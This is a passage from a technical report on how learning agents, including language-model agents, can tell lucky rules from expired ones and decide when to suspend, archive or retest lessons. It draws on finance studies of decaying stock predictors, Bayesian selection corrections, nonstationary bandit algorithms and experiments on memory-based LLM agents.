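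The agent cannot learn from more uses whether the rule was lucky or has expired, because both kinds of rule now succeed half the time. If the rule succeeds in 25 of another 50 uses, the chance that it is still valid drops to about 1%, but the odds between the other two explanations stay at about 1.8 to 1.

Success after the rule was selected but before it declined is much more informative. Suppose the rule had succeeded 34, 33 and then 25 times in three consecutive blocks of 50, with a 20% chance of breaking before each of the last two. The probability that it was lucky would be 10%, compared with 67% that it had expired and 23% that it was still valid. An agent should therefore record when it accepted a rule and keep the results from before and after that date separate.

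The answer also depends heavily on the two assumed numbers. This table returns to the record of 34 successes followed by 25.

| Share of rules that work | Chance that a working rule broke | Real, judged after 50 uses | Lucky, after 100 | Expired, after 100 | Still valid, after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 20% | 94% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 5% | 73% | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| 10% | 20% | 73% | 57% | 31% | 12% |
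| 10% | 50% | 73% | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 96% | 13% | 63% | 24% |

All these figures are valid only if outcomes are independent. If many of the first 50 uses came from one easy project, the factor of 24.9 is too large and the rule is more likely to have been lucky.

### Whether selection needs a further correction

The calculation doesn't use the number of rules the agent tried, whereas the deflated Sharpe ratio does. The statistician A. P. Dawid defended this way of reasoning in 1994, concluding that "for a Bayesian, the face-value approach is fully valid" (quoted in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, 2020). A Bayesian calculation already accounts for the data, so on this view it doesn't matter whether the agent chose the rule in advance or because of its score.

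Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 rules work. About 109 of the working rules will score exactly 34, and so will about 39 of the 9,000 useless ones, so 73% of the rules with that score work. If each rule's chance of working is independent of the others, that share is the same whether the agent picked the rules at random or picked them because they had the best score in a batch of 100.

*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) demonstrates the same thing with simulated drug trials. The drugs' true effects had a standard deviation of 1 and the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 2, so in theory the best estimate of each true effect is a fifth of the measured one. Senn compared 500 drugs picked at random with 500 that each had the highest measured effect in a group of ten. The best-fitting fraction was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the selected drugs. Selection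 inflated the measured effects, but shrinking every measurement to a fifth already corrects for that.

The 34 successes look less convincing under the deflated Sharpe ratio than under the Bayesian calculation because the ratio's threshold assumes that none of the 100 rules work. The Bayesian calculation assumes that about ten do. If it assumed that only one did, it would put the chance that the rule is real at only 20%.

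An agent rarely knows what share of its rules work. Senn points out that anyone who states a prior of this kind claims to know the whole population the candidates came from. The other nine drugs then add no information, because they are more draws from a known population. But if the drugs belong to a chemical family of unknown quality, the results for the other nine matter, because poor results suggest a poor family.

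Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, calculate how large the error can be. In one example, ten candidates have noise twice as large as the spread of their true values, and half the variance in those true values comes from a quality the whole group shares. An analyst who sees only the best score, 3.25, and ignores how it was chosen will estimate a true value of 0.65. Accounting for the selection lowers the estimate to 0.40. Ignoring selection can also make the estimate too low, when the candidates share luck more than they share quality. An analyst who uses all ten scores with the right model needs no separate correction.

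Selection also matters when the agent discards results for the same rule. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008), citing work by Mandel and Rinott, explains that selection changes the answer if every experiment has the same success probability, but not if each has its own. Suppose an agent tests one rule in batches of 50 until a batch has at least 34 successes, then keeps only that batch. Even a useless rule will eventually produce such a batch. If the kept batch has exactly 34 successes, the chance that the rule works is about 5%, not 73%. This is below the agent's initial 10% because a working rule's first passing batch would more often score above 34.

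An agent with a full log can use empirical Bayes to estimate the share of working rules instead of guessing it. If 10% of its 100 rules work, six or seven should have at least 33 successes. If 1% work, about two should. Chance alone can change these counts by two or more, so 100 rules give only a rough estimate.

### How published trading strategies decay

Finance has many lessons that later worked less well. Academic journals have published hundreds of predictors, characteristics of companies or their shares that seem to forecast stock returns. One example is momentum, the tendency of stocks that have risen recently to keep rising for a while. Each predictor implies a strategy of buying stocks with high predicted returns and betting against those with low ones.

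McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tracked 97 predictors of stock returns during the years each original study covered, between the end of those years and publication, and after publication. Any part of a predictor's success that came from lucky selection should disappear as soon as the original data end, while any decline caused by readers trading on it should mostly begin after publication. The gap between the two averaged 56 months, long enough to look for the first effect before the second.

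Returns were 26% lower in the gap before publication than in the original data, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on how much of the fall was due to luck, since some traders read research before journals publish it. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictors from the papers. Returns were still 53% lower after publication when they adjusted for anything that affected all predictors in the same month, so a general decline in returns doesn't explain most of the fall.

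McLean and Pontiff's year-by-year results also suggest that luck was only part of the cause. If the returns had been pure luck, they would have vanished as soon as the original data ended, but they stayed about as high for the next twelve months. One year of returns is noisy, though, and McLean and Pontiff advise caution about results split this finely.

Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, estimate luck by inferring the prior from 207 published predictors. They divide each predictor's average return by its standard error to get a score. In their simplest model, the true scores of all the ideas researchers tried follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and journals publish only results with a measured score above 2. If no idea worked, nearly all published scores would be only a little above 2. In fact, 74 of the 207 are above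 4, which chance would produce about once in 16,000 tries. A σ of about 3 fits the published scores, and the best estimate of a true score is then

estimate = [1 − 1 / (1 + σ²)] × measured score = 0.9 × measured score

Luck therefore accounts for about 10% of the measured return. Three more detailed models, including one from the same authors' earlier work, give estimates of 10% to 15%. Like the three-way calculation, the formula doesn't include the number of ideas tried, because the estimated prior already reflects how often ideas work.

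The model's weak point is that it relies on an assumption about how unpublished results are distributed, since nobody sees them. Chen and Zimmermann support the model with a search that kept every result. Of 18,113 strategies that other researchers built mechanically from accounting data, 30% had a score above 2 or below -2, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

Long after the original data ended, the predictors' returns were about 50% lower. Chen and Zimmermann attribute about 12 percentage points of the fall to luck and 38 to real change. The timing supports them. One month's return on these strategies is almost unrelated to the next, so the effect of luck should be gone within months. But the trailing three-year average return was down 25% three years after the data ended, 40% after five years and 50% after ten. Luck can't explain the part of the fall that came after the third year.

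The same reasoning gives a different answer for predicting the stock market as a whole, where luck seems to explain much more. Chen and Zimmermann look at 21 predictors whose original papers reported success at forecasting in real time. When other researchers repeated the tests, only ten pointed in the same direction, and only six passed a test at the 5% level. An agent that took its prior from one of these fields would misjudge whether a failing lesson in the other was lucky or had expired.

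### Overfitting or trading by others

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, emphasize overfitting more. They rebuilt 72 published strategies and kept the 60 with a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3 in the original data. After publication, the ratios fell by 43% on average, and the median strategy kept 55% of its original ratio.

They then looked for what predicted which strategies would fall furthest. The main predictor was publication date, which explained 30% of the variation. Each later year added about five percentage points to the fall. This fits both explanations, since later researchers may have searched harder for something new, and later traders may have copied published ideas faster.

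A combined measure of overfitting explained about another 15%. It included the number of operations needed to calculate a strategy's signal and how much its results depended on a few stocks. A combined measure of how easily other traders could exploit a strategy explained almost nothing more.

These regressions explain differences between strategies, not the size of the average decline. If traders had copied every published strategy to the same extent, copying could have caused the whole decline without explaining any of the differences. So copying could have had a large effect despite its weak result in the regressions.

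Falck and colleagues also suggest that performance fell too quickly for copying to be the cause. The fall began about 18 months before publication, and they link that timing to early versions of the papers. But if the strategies had only been lucky, their performance should have fallen as soon as the original data ended. In McLean and Pontiff's sample, that was more than four years before publication on average. If the strategies Falck and colleagues studied were similar, the fall began later than expected from luck. Falck and colleagues conclude that both luck and copying contributed.

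McLean and Pontiff have more direct evidence of copying. After a predictor was published, short sellers increased their bets against the stocks with low predicted returns, relative to those with high predicted returns. Predictors kept more of their returns when they relied on stocks that are costly or risky to trade, as we would expect if cost and risk kept other traders away. Returns fell furthest for the predictors with the highest original returns, but this doesn't help us tell copying from luck, because very high returns attract traders and also tend to contain more luck.

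Publication may not have alerted the traders, however. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) built about 29,000 predictors from accounting ratios without theory. They matched published predictors with ratios that had scored above 2 over the same years. The published predictors later kept 53% of their returns and the mechanical ones kept 51%. If publication had caused most of the decline, we would expect the mechanical ones to have kept more, unless they overlapped heavily with published ideas. Some did, since the search turned up several themes already in the literature.

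One of their results separates luck from change especially well. The 20 groups of ratios that had best predicted returns from 1963 to 1980 did as well on average from 1981 to 2004. After 2004, their returns were only 40% as large as in the original period. If the groups had only been lucky picks, their returns would have fallen from 1981, so these lessons had held for decades before they expired.

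Expiry therefore looks like the larger part of the decline in published stock predictors, but its cause is less clear. Lee (2025), in *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*, warns that changes in risk, volatility and trading costs can produce the same pattern as crowding (too many investors using one strategy). Liu found only limited signs of crowding among the strategies that banks and asset managers sold. The number of similar strategies launched around the same time didn't predict the average fall. That number did affect how well backtests predicted the next six months, but not the next twelve.

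An agent's rule can also expire because others copy it, for example when rival sellers start sending the same kind of email. If the agent can tell that this happened, it has reason to expect the rule to stay expired as long as the rivals keep sending those emails.

### When to suspend a lesson

The agent doesn't have to settle the diagnosis before it stops using a rule. A lucky rule and an expired one do equally badly now, so only the chance that the rule still works matters. Let V be that chance, g the gain per use if the rule works and l the loss per use if it doesn't, both compared with what the agent would do otherwise. It should suspend the rule when the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

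(1 − V) × l > V × g, or equivalently V < l / (l + g)

Suppose the agent has a default method that succeeds 55% of the time. Compared with that default, a working rule raises the success rate by ten percentage points, and a useless or expired one lowers it by five. The agent should therefore suspend the rule when V is below 5/15, or 33%. After a first record with 34 successes, this happens if the rule succeeds 27 or fewer times in the next 50 uses. With 25 successes, for example, V is 12%. A rule that still works has a 7% chance of scoring 27 or fewer, and a rule that succeeds only half the time has a 76% chance.

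The threshold depends on the stakes. If the agent would otherwise act at random, following a useless rule is no worse, so the agent can keep using it. But suppose the agent uses the rule to decide which files are safe to delete, and a bad deletion does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good. Then the agent should suspend the rule as soon as V drops below 99%.

An agent that waits for near-certainty, either before adopting a rule or before dropping it, can wait too long. Bonacorsi (2026), in *Certified Alpha Capacity*, calculates how long a trading signal must last for a trader to validate it before it fades. The trader accepts a 5% chance of adopting a worthless signal and wants a 90% chance of adopting a real one. In a simple version of the model, the signal's strength declines exponentially, and the trader can validate it only if

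SR² × half-life / (2 ln 2) ≥ (z₁ + z₂)²

SR is the signal's initial annual Sharpe ratio, and the half-life is the number of years its strength takes to halve. The terms z₁ and z₂ are the standard normal levels for the two error limits. With 100 candidates, the trader divides the 5% by 100, which gives z₁ = 3.29, while z₂ is 1.28. A signal with a Sharpe ratio of 2 then needs a half-life of about 7.24 years. If it were the only candidate, about three years would be enough.

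By the same formula, the advantage of a working rule in the running example would need a half-life of about 290 uses for the agent to validate the rule to this standard while it is still worth much. An agent whose environment changes faster than that has to act on weaker evidence and limit the harm a wrong rule can do. Bonacorsi also shows that when there is barely enough time to test a signal, a trader who checks the evidence partway through can preserve far more of the signal's value than one who checks only at the end.

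After suspending a rule, the agent can use the diagnosis to decide whether to archive or delete it. Suppose the conditions from the rule's first 50 uses return and the agent brings the rule back. If the rule had expired, it now beats the default by ten percentage points over 200 uses, a gain of 20 successes. If it had only been lucky, it does five points worse than the default for perhaps 50 uses before the agent drops it again, a loss of 2.5 successes.

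Ignoring the small chance that the rule never stopped working, the probability that it was lucky rises from 57% to 64%, and the probability that it expired rises from 31% to 36%. Bringing the rule back would then gain an average of 0.36 × 20 − 0.64 × 2.5, or about 5.5 successes. The rule is worth archiving even though it was probably lucky, provided that the old conditions have a reasonable chance of returning and storing it takes few resources. If only 1% of the agent's rules work, the chance that this one had expired drops to about 5%, and bringing it back would lose about 1.4 successes on average. The agent should then delete the rule and keep only its entry in the log of trials.

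## Retesting lessons the agent has stopped using

When an agent stops using a rule, it also stops collecting evidence about it. An agent that follows a lesson to do something sees a new outcome each time and will eventually notice if the lesson is wrong, but it gets no such evidence from a lesson to avoid something. Suppose a coding agent notes that a search tool always times out, and a programmer fixes the tool the next day. The agent may work around the tool for months because it never tries it again.

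This problem remains even when outcomes are predictable. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) points out that an inferior action can become the best one without any change in the rewards of the action the agent is using.

### The hot stove effect

An "avoid this" lesson can also be wrong from the start. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, show that repeating whatever has succeeded creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, which they call the hot stove effect. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the name to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on any stove, hot or cold. The agent corrects its error when early luck makes an action look too good, because it keeps using that action, but when early luck makes an action look too bad,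 the agent avoids it and the error remains.

If the agent in the running example tries each rule five times and drops any rule that succeeds fewer than three times, it will drop 24% of the working rules. Their recorded success rate will average 35%, although their true rate is 65%, and no later outcome will correct the record because the agent has stopped using them. This underestimate of dropped rules is called the hot stove effect, and it is the reverse of selection luck, which makes the rules an agent keeps look better than they are.

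The bias remains even if the agent uses a disappointing action less often instead of dropping it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It draws ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative. The expected average of all its draws is −0.14, and 59% of such learners end up with an average below zero. Bad early draws count for more in the final average because fewer draws follow them. The bias grows with the variability of the payoffs, so it is strongest against risky options.

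An agent can reduce the bias by learning more slowly. If it tries each rule ten times and drops those that succeed fewer than five times, it loses only 9% of the working rules. But it also uses every useless rule at least ten times. Denrell and March warn that such protections make a learner more likely to persist with poor options.

### How often to retest

Suppose an agent is avoiding an action that no longer works. Let c be the loss from one probe (a single retest), and G the gain the agent misses at each step once the action works again. The action recovers at rate h per step, and the agent needs k probes to notice a recovery.

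If the agent probes once every d steps, probing costs c/d per step. After a recovery, about kd steps pass before the agent notices, at a cost of kdG. Recoveries arrive at rate h, so this adds hkGd per step on average:

cost per step = c/d + hkGd

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives c/d² = hkG, so the best gap is

d = √[ c / (hkG) ]

With c = G = 1, k = 5 and h = 1/1000, the best gap between probes is √200, or about 14 steps. The agent notices a recovery after about 71 steps. It loses about 0.07 per step to probing and another 0.07 to missed gains, or 0.14 in total.

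The agent needs only a rough guess at h. A guess four times too high or too low makes the gap wrong by a factor of two, which raises the total loss by just 25%. The agent should also stop retesting near the end of its work, when it has little time left to benefit from a recovery. With these numbers, retesting isn't worthwhile when fewer than about 280 steps remain.

If the agent makes all five probes in a row every D steps, the next batch comes an average of only D/2 steps after a lesson recovers. The best D is √[2kc/(hG)], or 100 steps, which reduces the total loss per step from 0.14 with spread-out probes to 0.10. The danger is that five probes on one difficult project may all fail for the same reason.

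Small improvements take many uses to detect. In the running example, a working rule adds ten percentage points to the default method's success rate, and a useless one subtracts five. The e-value test takes about 66 uses to tell them apart. If recoveries come once in 1,000 steps, the best plan is to use the suspended rule 66 times in a row about every 260 steps. The total loss is then about 2.6 percentage points of success per step, a quarter of what the rule adds when it works. Retesting loses much less when a single probe can show whether a lesson holds again, as with a tool that either responds or times out.

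### Bandits with changing rewards

Computer scientists study this problem as a nonstationary multi-armed bandit. At each step, an agent chooses one of K actions, or arms, and sees the reward for that action only. Its regret is the expected total reward from choosing the best action at every step, minus the expected total it receives. If an agent uses a default that succeeds 55% of the time for 200 steps after a rule has recovered to a 65% success rate, its regret over those steps is 20 expected successes.

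A standard method for fixed rewards is the upper-confidence rule, or UCB. For each action, the agent adds a bonus to the average reward, then chooses the action with the highest sum. For rewards between 0 and 1, a typical bonus is

√(ξ ln t / n)

where t is the current step, n is how often the agent has tried the action and ξ is a constant, often near ½. In a fixed environment, the agent tries each inferior action only about ln T times in T steps, so its regret grows very slowly.

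That efficiency is a weakness when rewards change. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, prove that if an agent's regret over T steps is R when nothing changes, its regret in some changing environment is at least a constant times T/R. An agent that tries an action N times in T steps must hardly try it during some stretch of roughly T/N steps, so it can miss an improvement that lasts only that long. An agent with a regret of about ln T in a fixed environment can therefore have a regret of at least about T/ln T in a changing one. No agent can keep both regrets below the order of √T. With one expected recovery in T steps (h = 1/T), the retest formula gives a total loss of 2√(ckGT), which is also of order √T.

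Garivier and Moulines analyze two rules that reduce the influence of old outcomes. Sliding-window UCB calculates averages and counts from the last τ steps only, and discounted UCB gives older outcomes less weight. As an avoided action's old tries drop out or lose weight, its count falls and its bonus rises until the agent tries it again. With a window of 1,000 steps and a best action that has a 65% success rate, the bonus formula leads the agent to try an action with a 50% success rate about 77 times in every 1,000 steps, and one with a 10% success rate about nine times.

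In one simulation by Garivier and Moulines, the first action succeeded 50% of the time. The third action's success rate rose from 40% to 90% at step 3,000 and fell back at step 5,000. Ordinary UCB detected the rise quickly because the third action had been close enough to the best that the agent was still testing it. After the fall, UCB took a very long time to return to the first action. Both forgetting rules switched back much sooner, although Garivier and Moulines had tuned them using the number of changes and the length of the run.

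Retesting does little good if the agent adds the new results to a long old record. If an action has failed 100 times, it needs 100 successes in a row to bring its average up to 50%. At one probe every 14 steps, that takes 1,400 steps. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) studies this effect in agents that usually choose the action with the best average but sometimes choose at random. Whatever its share of random choices, such an agent can lose an average of at least one-eighth of the maximum reward per step because of a single change in the environment. An agent should therefore judge its probes separately from the outcomes that led it to avoid the action.

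#### What the agent must know in advance

If the environment changes C times in T steps, sliding-window UCB has regret of order √(C T ln T), provided the differences between actions don't shrink as T grows. To achieve this, the agent has to know C and T when it sets the window. For 10,000 steps and two changes, the recommended window is about 430 steps.

Without that condition on the differences, Mendelson and Tadmor prove that no window can keep worst-case regret below the order of T^(2/3), even with at most one change. Other policies have worst-case regret of only about √T. This difference matters only for extremely long runs. With two actions, their lower bound on regret for sliding windows exceeds the upper bound for one of those policies, EXP3.S, only after more than a trillion steps.

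Counting changes measures slow drift poorly, because every step is a small change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, instead use total variation V, which adds up the largest change in any action's expected reward at each step. They prove that with K actions and T steps, the best achievable regret is of order (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of K.

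Suppose V is 0.5 over T = 10,000 steps. Leaving out constants and the number of actions, √(CT) is 100 if all the change comes from one jump (C = 1) and about 3,200 if it comes from 1,000 tiny changes (C = 1,000). V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) is 368 in both cases. When V is known, *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) sets the discount factor at 1 − K^(−1/3) × (T/V)^(−2/3), where K is the number of actions. With two actions and these numbers, the factor is 0.9989, so the agent's memory is roughly 900 steps.

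An agent rarely knows either number. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents a method, MASTER, that needs neither and still achieves the better of the two orders of regret. It schedules copies of an ordinary learning algorithm to run for different lengths of time and always follows the active copy with the shortest run. Short runs can reveal large changes quickly, and longer runs can reveal small ones.

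This guarantee has little practical value so far. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, 2024) proves that MASTER's test for change doesn't trigger in runs of practical length, so the method behaves much like one that restarts at random. In simulations, methods that restart when they detect a change consistently did better. MASTER tests for regret that is too high for a stable environment, while *DAL* (2025) tests for changes in the rewards themselves. DAL also needs no advance knowledge, and it outperformed earlier methods on both synthetic and real data.

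### Replaying an action when memory looks wrong

*GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) applies retesting to agents built on language models. The system stores records, each containing a situation, an action and its outcome. After each action, it looks up earlier outcomes of the same action in matching situations. If the proportion of those outcomes that match the new one is below a threshold ε, the system counts the new outcome as a surprise. After a set number of surprises in a row for the same situation and action, it repeats the action several times and replaces the old records with the new outcomes.

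One test used WebShop, a simulated shopping site. After the agent clicked "Buy Now", an advertisement page appeared with several buttons, only one of which led back to the purchase. Yin and Du changed the correct button twice. With GPT-4o and a memory that only retrieved old records, the success rate fell from 85% to 0% after each change. With GLOVE, it was 85% after the first change and 95% after the second. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

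The clearest example of the hot stove effect comes from FrozenLake, a grid that the agent has to cross without falling into holes. After the map first changed, moving down from a certain square led into a hole. The second change made that move safe again. Yin and Du used the model Qwen3-30B to compare GLOVE with simpler ways of updating memory. This table shows four of the seven methods.

| Method | Successes after first change | Successes after second change | Total successes in 310 steps |
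|---|---|---|---|
| GLOVE | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 31 |
| Keep only the latest outcome | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 16 |
| Reset a record when a change detector raises an alarm | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 14 |
| Clear all memory every 30 steps | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 18 |

The agent that kept only the latest outcome for each move never moved down in its 381 actions after the second change, because its latest outcome for that move was still the fall into the hole. A passive change detector also failed, because without new attempts it had no new outcomes to examine. Clearing the memory let the agent try the move again but also erased records that were still correct. GLOVE's 310 steps already included the 30 it spent on replays, so its advantage didn't come from extra steps.

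After the second change, the success rate was 75% with GLOVE and 0% with simple retrieval in each of ten runs. Because the maps were fixed and every run gave the same counts, the repetition is little evidence that the result would hold on other maps.

Yin and Du say GLOVE can also check suspect records for actions the agent avoids. But their published algorithm starts a replay only after an action the agent has just taken, and has no step for choosing an avoided action to test. Another of their experiments, in which the better of two goals on a map became the worse one, suggests why this matters. GLOVE could detect that the goal the agent was visiting now gave a smaller reward, but it couldn't detect that the other goal had improved until the agent went there. GPT-4o started exploring again with GLOVE and scored 97.5, compared with 50 with simple retrieval. Qwen3-30B scored 50 with or without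 GLOVE, perhaps because it never tried the other goal.

The replays also take time. In one WebShop comparison, adding GLOVE to an agent whose memories fade with age added only two steps before any change, but raised total steps from 128 to 254 after the first change and from 136 to 419 after the second. How the system matches situations also matters. When it ignored product details such as color and size, it spent about 39 steps per attempt on checks instead of 1.5, and the average reward was lower.

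### Noisy outcomes

In FrozenLake, one replay shows whether a move is safe. Noisy outcomes require many more. If an action has m possible outcomes, Yin and Du prove that the following number of replays is enough to estimate their probabilities with a total absolute error of at most e, with confidence 1 − δ:

replays ≥ 2 × [m ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / e²

For success or failure (m = 2), a total error of 0.2 and 95% confidence, the bound gives about 219 replays. A total error of 0.2 means the success rate may be off by ten percentage points, since the failure rate is off by the same amount. The bound is conservative, and a standard approximation gives about 96 replays. Even 96 is far too many for a sales agent, because each replay is a message to a real customer.

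The surprise rule can also miss a large change when both outcomes were already common. Suppose a lesson's success rate falls from 80% to 50%. Failures make up 20% of the old record, so if ε is 10%, no failure will count as a surprise, and GLOVE will never start a replay.

Raising ε to 25% makes every failure a surprise. If two surprises in a row trigger a replay, the agent will start a replay about once every 30 uses while the rule still works, and after about six uses once the rule's success rate has fallen to 50%. At this setting, the surprise rule only counts failures in a row, so Page's detector would be a better trigger for noisy outcomes.

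### Choosing what to retest

An agent with many suspended lessons loses too much by retesting them all. Suppose it avoids 100 actions, and on average one of them recovers every 1,000 steps. Each action needs five probes, and the losses are the same as before. Even if the agent batches the probes, the best schedule uses half of its steps. The agent then loses about 1 per step in total, as much as it could lose by never retesting anything.

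Some actions are too far behind the best one to be worth retesting. If no success rate can move by more than ten percentage points over the rest of the agent's work, an action at 40% can't overtake one at 65%. Zhang applies this reasoning to rewards without noise. The agent tries every action once and permanently drops those that trail the best by more than twice the largest possible change. It then retests the others at regular intervals. With ten actions left, 10,000 steps and a largest possible change of ten points, the interval is about 450 steps. Zhang warns against dropping actions this way without a reliable limit on how much rewards can change.

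It also helps to record why the agent dropped a lesson, because the reason can show when to retest it. If the record says "the search tool times out in version 2.3" instead of just "avoid the search tool", the agent can leave the tool alone until the version changes. It can then test the tool immediately, because the tool is far more likely to start working again at that step than at any other.

### Actions too costly or dangerous to retest

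The retest formula also shows when an agent shouldn't probe at all. With k = 5 and h = 1/1000, a probe isn't worth making, even in batches, if the loss from making it exceeds about 100 times G. An agent that once deleted a customer's files with a certain command shouldn't run the command again to see whether it is now safe.

To retest a lesson without taking the real action, the agent might read the release notes, run the command on a copy of the files, or check the results of people who still use the command. A test on a copy is informative only if the copy behaves like the real system. If the only remaining test is the real action, the agent can ask a person to approve a small trial that it can undo.

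When an action is unsafe to repeat, GLOVE stops retrieving the contradicted record and waits for evidence from ordinary work or safe checks. In FrozenLake, the version that waits recovered six episodes later than the version with replays after the first change, and nine episodes later after the second. Waiting works if the agent will face the same choice again and is willing to take the action. If the agent still avoids the action, it gets no evidence about it unless someone else takes it.

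Some prohibitions come from people's instructions rather than from the agent's experience. If a person has told an agent not to email a certain client, a friendly reply to a test message wouldn't show that the instruction has expired. Yin and Du recommend human approval for irreversible actions and fixed policies that override learned experience. An agent should therefore record whether each "avoid this" rule came from its own results or from someone with the authority to set it, and retest only the first kind.

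## What language-model agents do when conditions change

A language model reads its past outcomes as text, with no fixed formula for weighing them. In tests up to late 2026, agents built on these models were often slow to abandon a choice that had stopped working. They also kept relying on stored lessons after new evidence had made them invalid. Some lessons became unreliable even in a stable environment because the agents kept rewriting them.

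### Slow to leave a losing option

Psychologists use a task called reversal learning to study how people adapt when a good choice turns bad. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, gave a version of it to three language models. In each game, the model chose between two planets 250 times, and each choice won or lost 100 gold coins. At first one planet won 80% of the time and the other 20%. Later the planets became equally good or swapped odds. The instructions included a warning that the better planet might change several times, and each prompt listed all earlier choices and results. Each model played 200 games with the conditions in a fixed cycle and 200 with them in random order.

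All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time. After a loss, they switched 4% to 24% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, though the human results seem to come from an earlier experiment. The table gives the models' results on the fixed cycle. Its third column shows perseveration, the number of times in a row a player chose the formerly better planet after a reversal.

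| Player | Switched after a loss | Perseveration | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 19.6 choices | 84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.1% | 7.3 choices | 120 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 7.2 choices | 126 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 choices | 137 |

Even the better planet loses one time in five, so staying after a loss can be reasonable. In a simplified game where the odds swap about once in ten choices, an ideal player who has been winning would ignore one loss and switch after a second in a row. Once their planet began losing 80% of the time, that player would take 2.8 choices on average to leave it, close to the human figure. GPT-5.2 and Gemini took more than seven, although no condition lasted longer than 16 choices.

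When the conditions came in random order, perseveration rose to between 10 and 27 choices, but these figures are harder to interpret. Under the paper's definition, a count starts whenever a condition with one better planet begins, even if the same planet was better the last time the odds were unequal. In random order that happens about a quarter of the time, and staying with that planet is then correct. DeepSeek's averages are also longer than any single condition, so its counts must have continued into later conditions.

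Total wins are not very informative in this task. On the fixed cycle, GPT-5.2 won slightly less often than the 125 times a player would average by flipping a coin, and Gemini won about that often. The game moved to a new condition once a player had chosen the better planet in seven of the last ten choices, so players lost their advantage soon after finding it. In random order, Gemini won 136 times, almost as often as people. Wang and colleagues conclude that a player can behave rigidly and still get a high total, but neither total is high, since a player who always knew the odds would win about 175 times.

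To find the cause of the rigidity, the team also fitted the choices to a formula that moves a value estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new outcome. On the fixed cycle, DeepSeek's estimates moved 42% of the way after a win and only 3% after a loss. Gemini's moved about 25% either way, but it nearly always chose the option with the higher estimate, however small the difference. A second formula, in which each outcome also changes the estimate for the planet not chosen, gave Gemini 37% for wins and 14% for losses, so it is unclear from the choices alone whether Gemini underweights losses.

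Newer models have since replaced all three. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports that models and people behaved similarly in another text-based reversal task. Each response had a fixed result within each of two hidden contexts, so a single surprising result could reveal a switch. GLOVE, the system that replays suspect actions, also did well when one replay was enough to show whether conditions had changed. Models may have more trouble deciding whether a few losses reflect noise or a real change.

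In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took command-line tasks that agents had completed and identified an assumption behind each success, such as where a tool was or how it behaved. They then changed the environment so that the assumption was false but the task was still solvable. Agents did substantially worse on the changed tasks. They often came across evidence of the change but didn't work out its cause or revise their strategy.

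An agent may also see no evidence that its environment has changed unless it looks. *Experience Rot* (2026) keeps an agent's own experience fixed, changes the environment, and measures whether the agent checks before reusing what it learned. It cites a study of the interfaces that programs use to access online services, in which 44 of 61 constraints stated only in written documentation failed silently, compared with none of 111 that a machine could check. An agent that waits for an error message before doubting a lesson would miss most changes to constraints that appear only in documentation.

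### Copying stored experience

An agent that uses records of its past tasks as examples can repeat its own mistakes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested agents that answered questions about hospital records, planned a car's path, and identified attacks on networked devices. Each agent retrieved records of similar past tasks to use as examples. The more closely a new task matched a stored one, the more closely the agent's output matched the stored output, including any errors. When the agent stored its new output, the errors could spread to later tasks.

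The table shows how success rates depended on what the agents kept.

| What the agent kept | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that agreed with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, minus records with poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

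For the last row, the agent deleted a record only if it had retrieved the record a minimum number of times and the tasks the record was used in had a low average score. This is a simple way of judging lessons by their results. The driving gain is small enough to be chance, but the other two are larger. The method works only when the agent can score the results accurately. When a language model supplied the scores instead of the known answers, the same deletion rule lowered success from 37.0% to 34.0% in driving and from 60.7% to 53.1% on network attacks.

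Copying also makes stored records weaker evidence than they appear. If ten records support the same action, nine may be copies of the first, so the agent shouldn't count them as ten independent successes.

Xiong and colleagues also sorted the tasks into three groups and presented one group after another, so that the mix of tasks changed abruptly. Performance was about the same as without the shift. But the correct answer to each task never changed, so the shift didn't make any earlier lessons out of date. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than current ones.

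### Lessons that decay through rewriting

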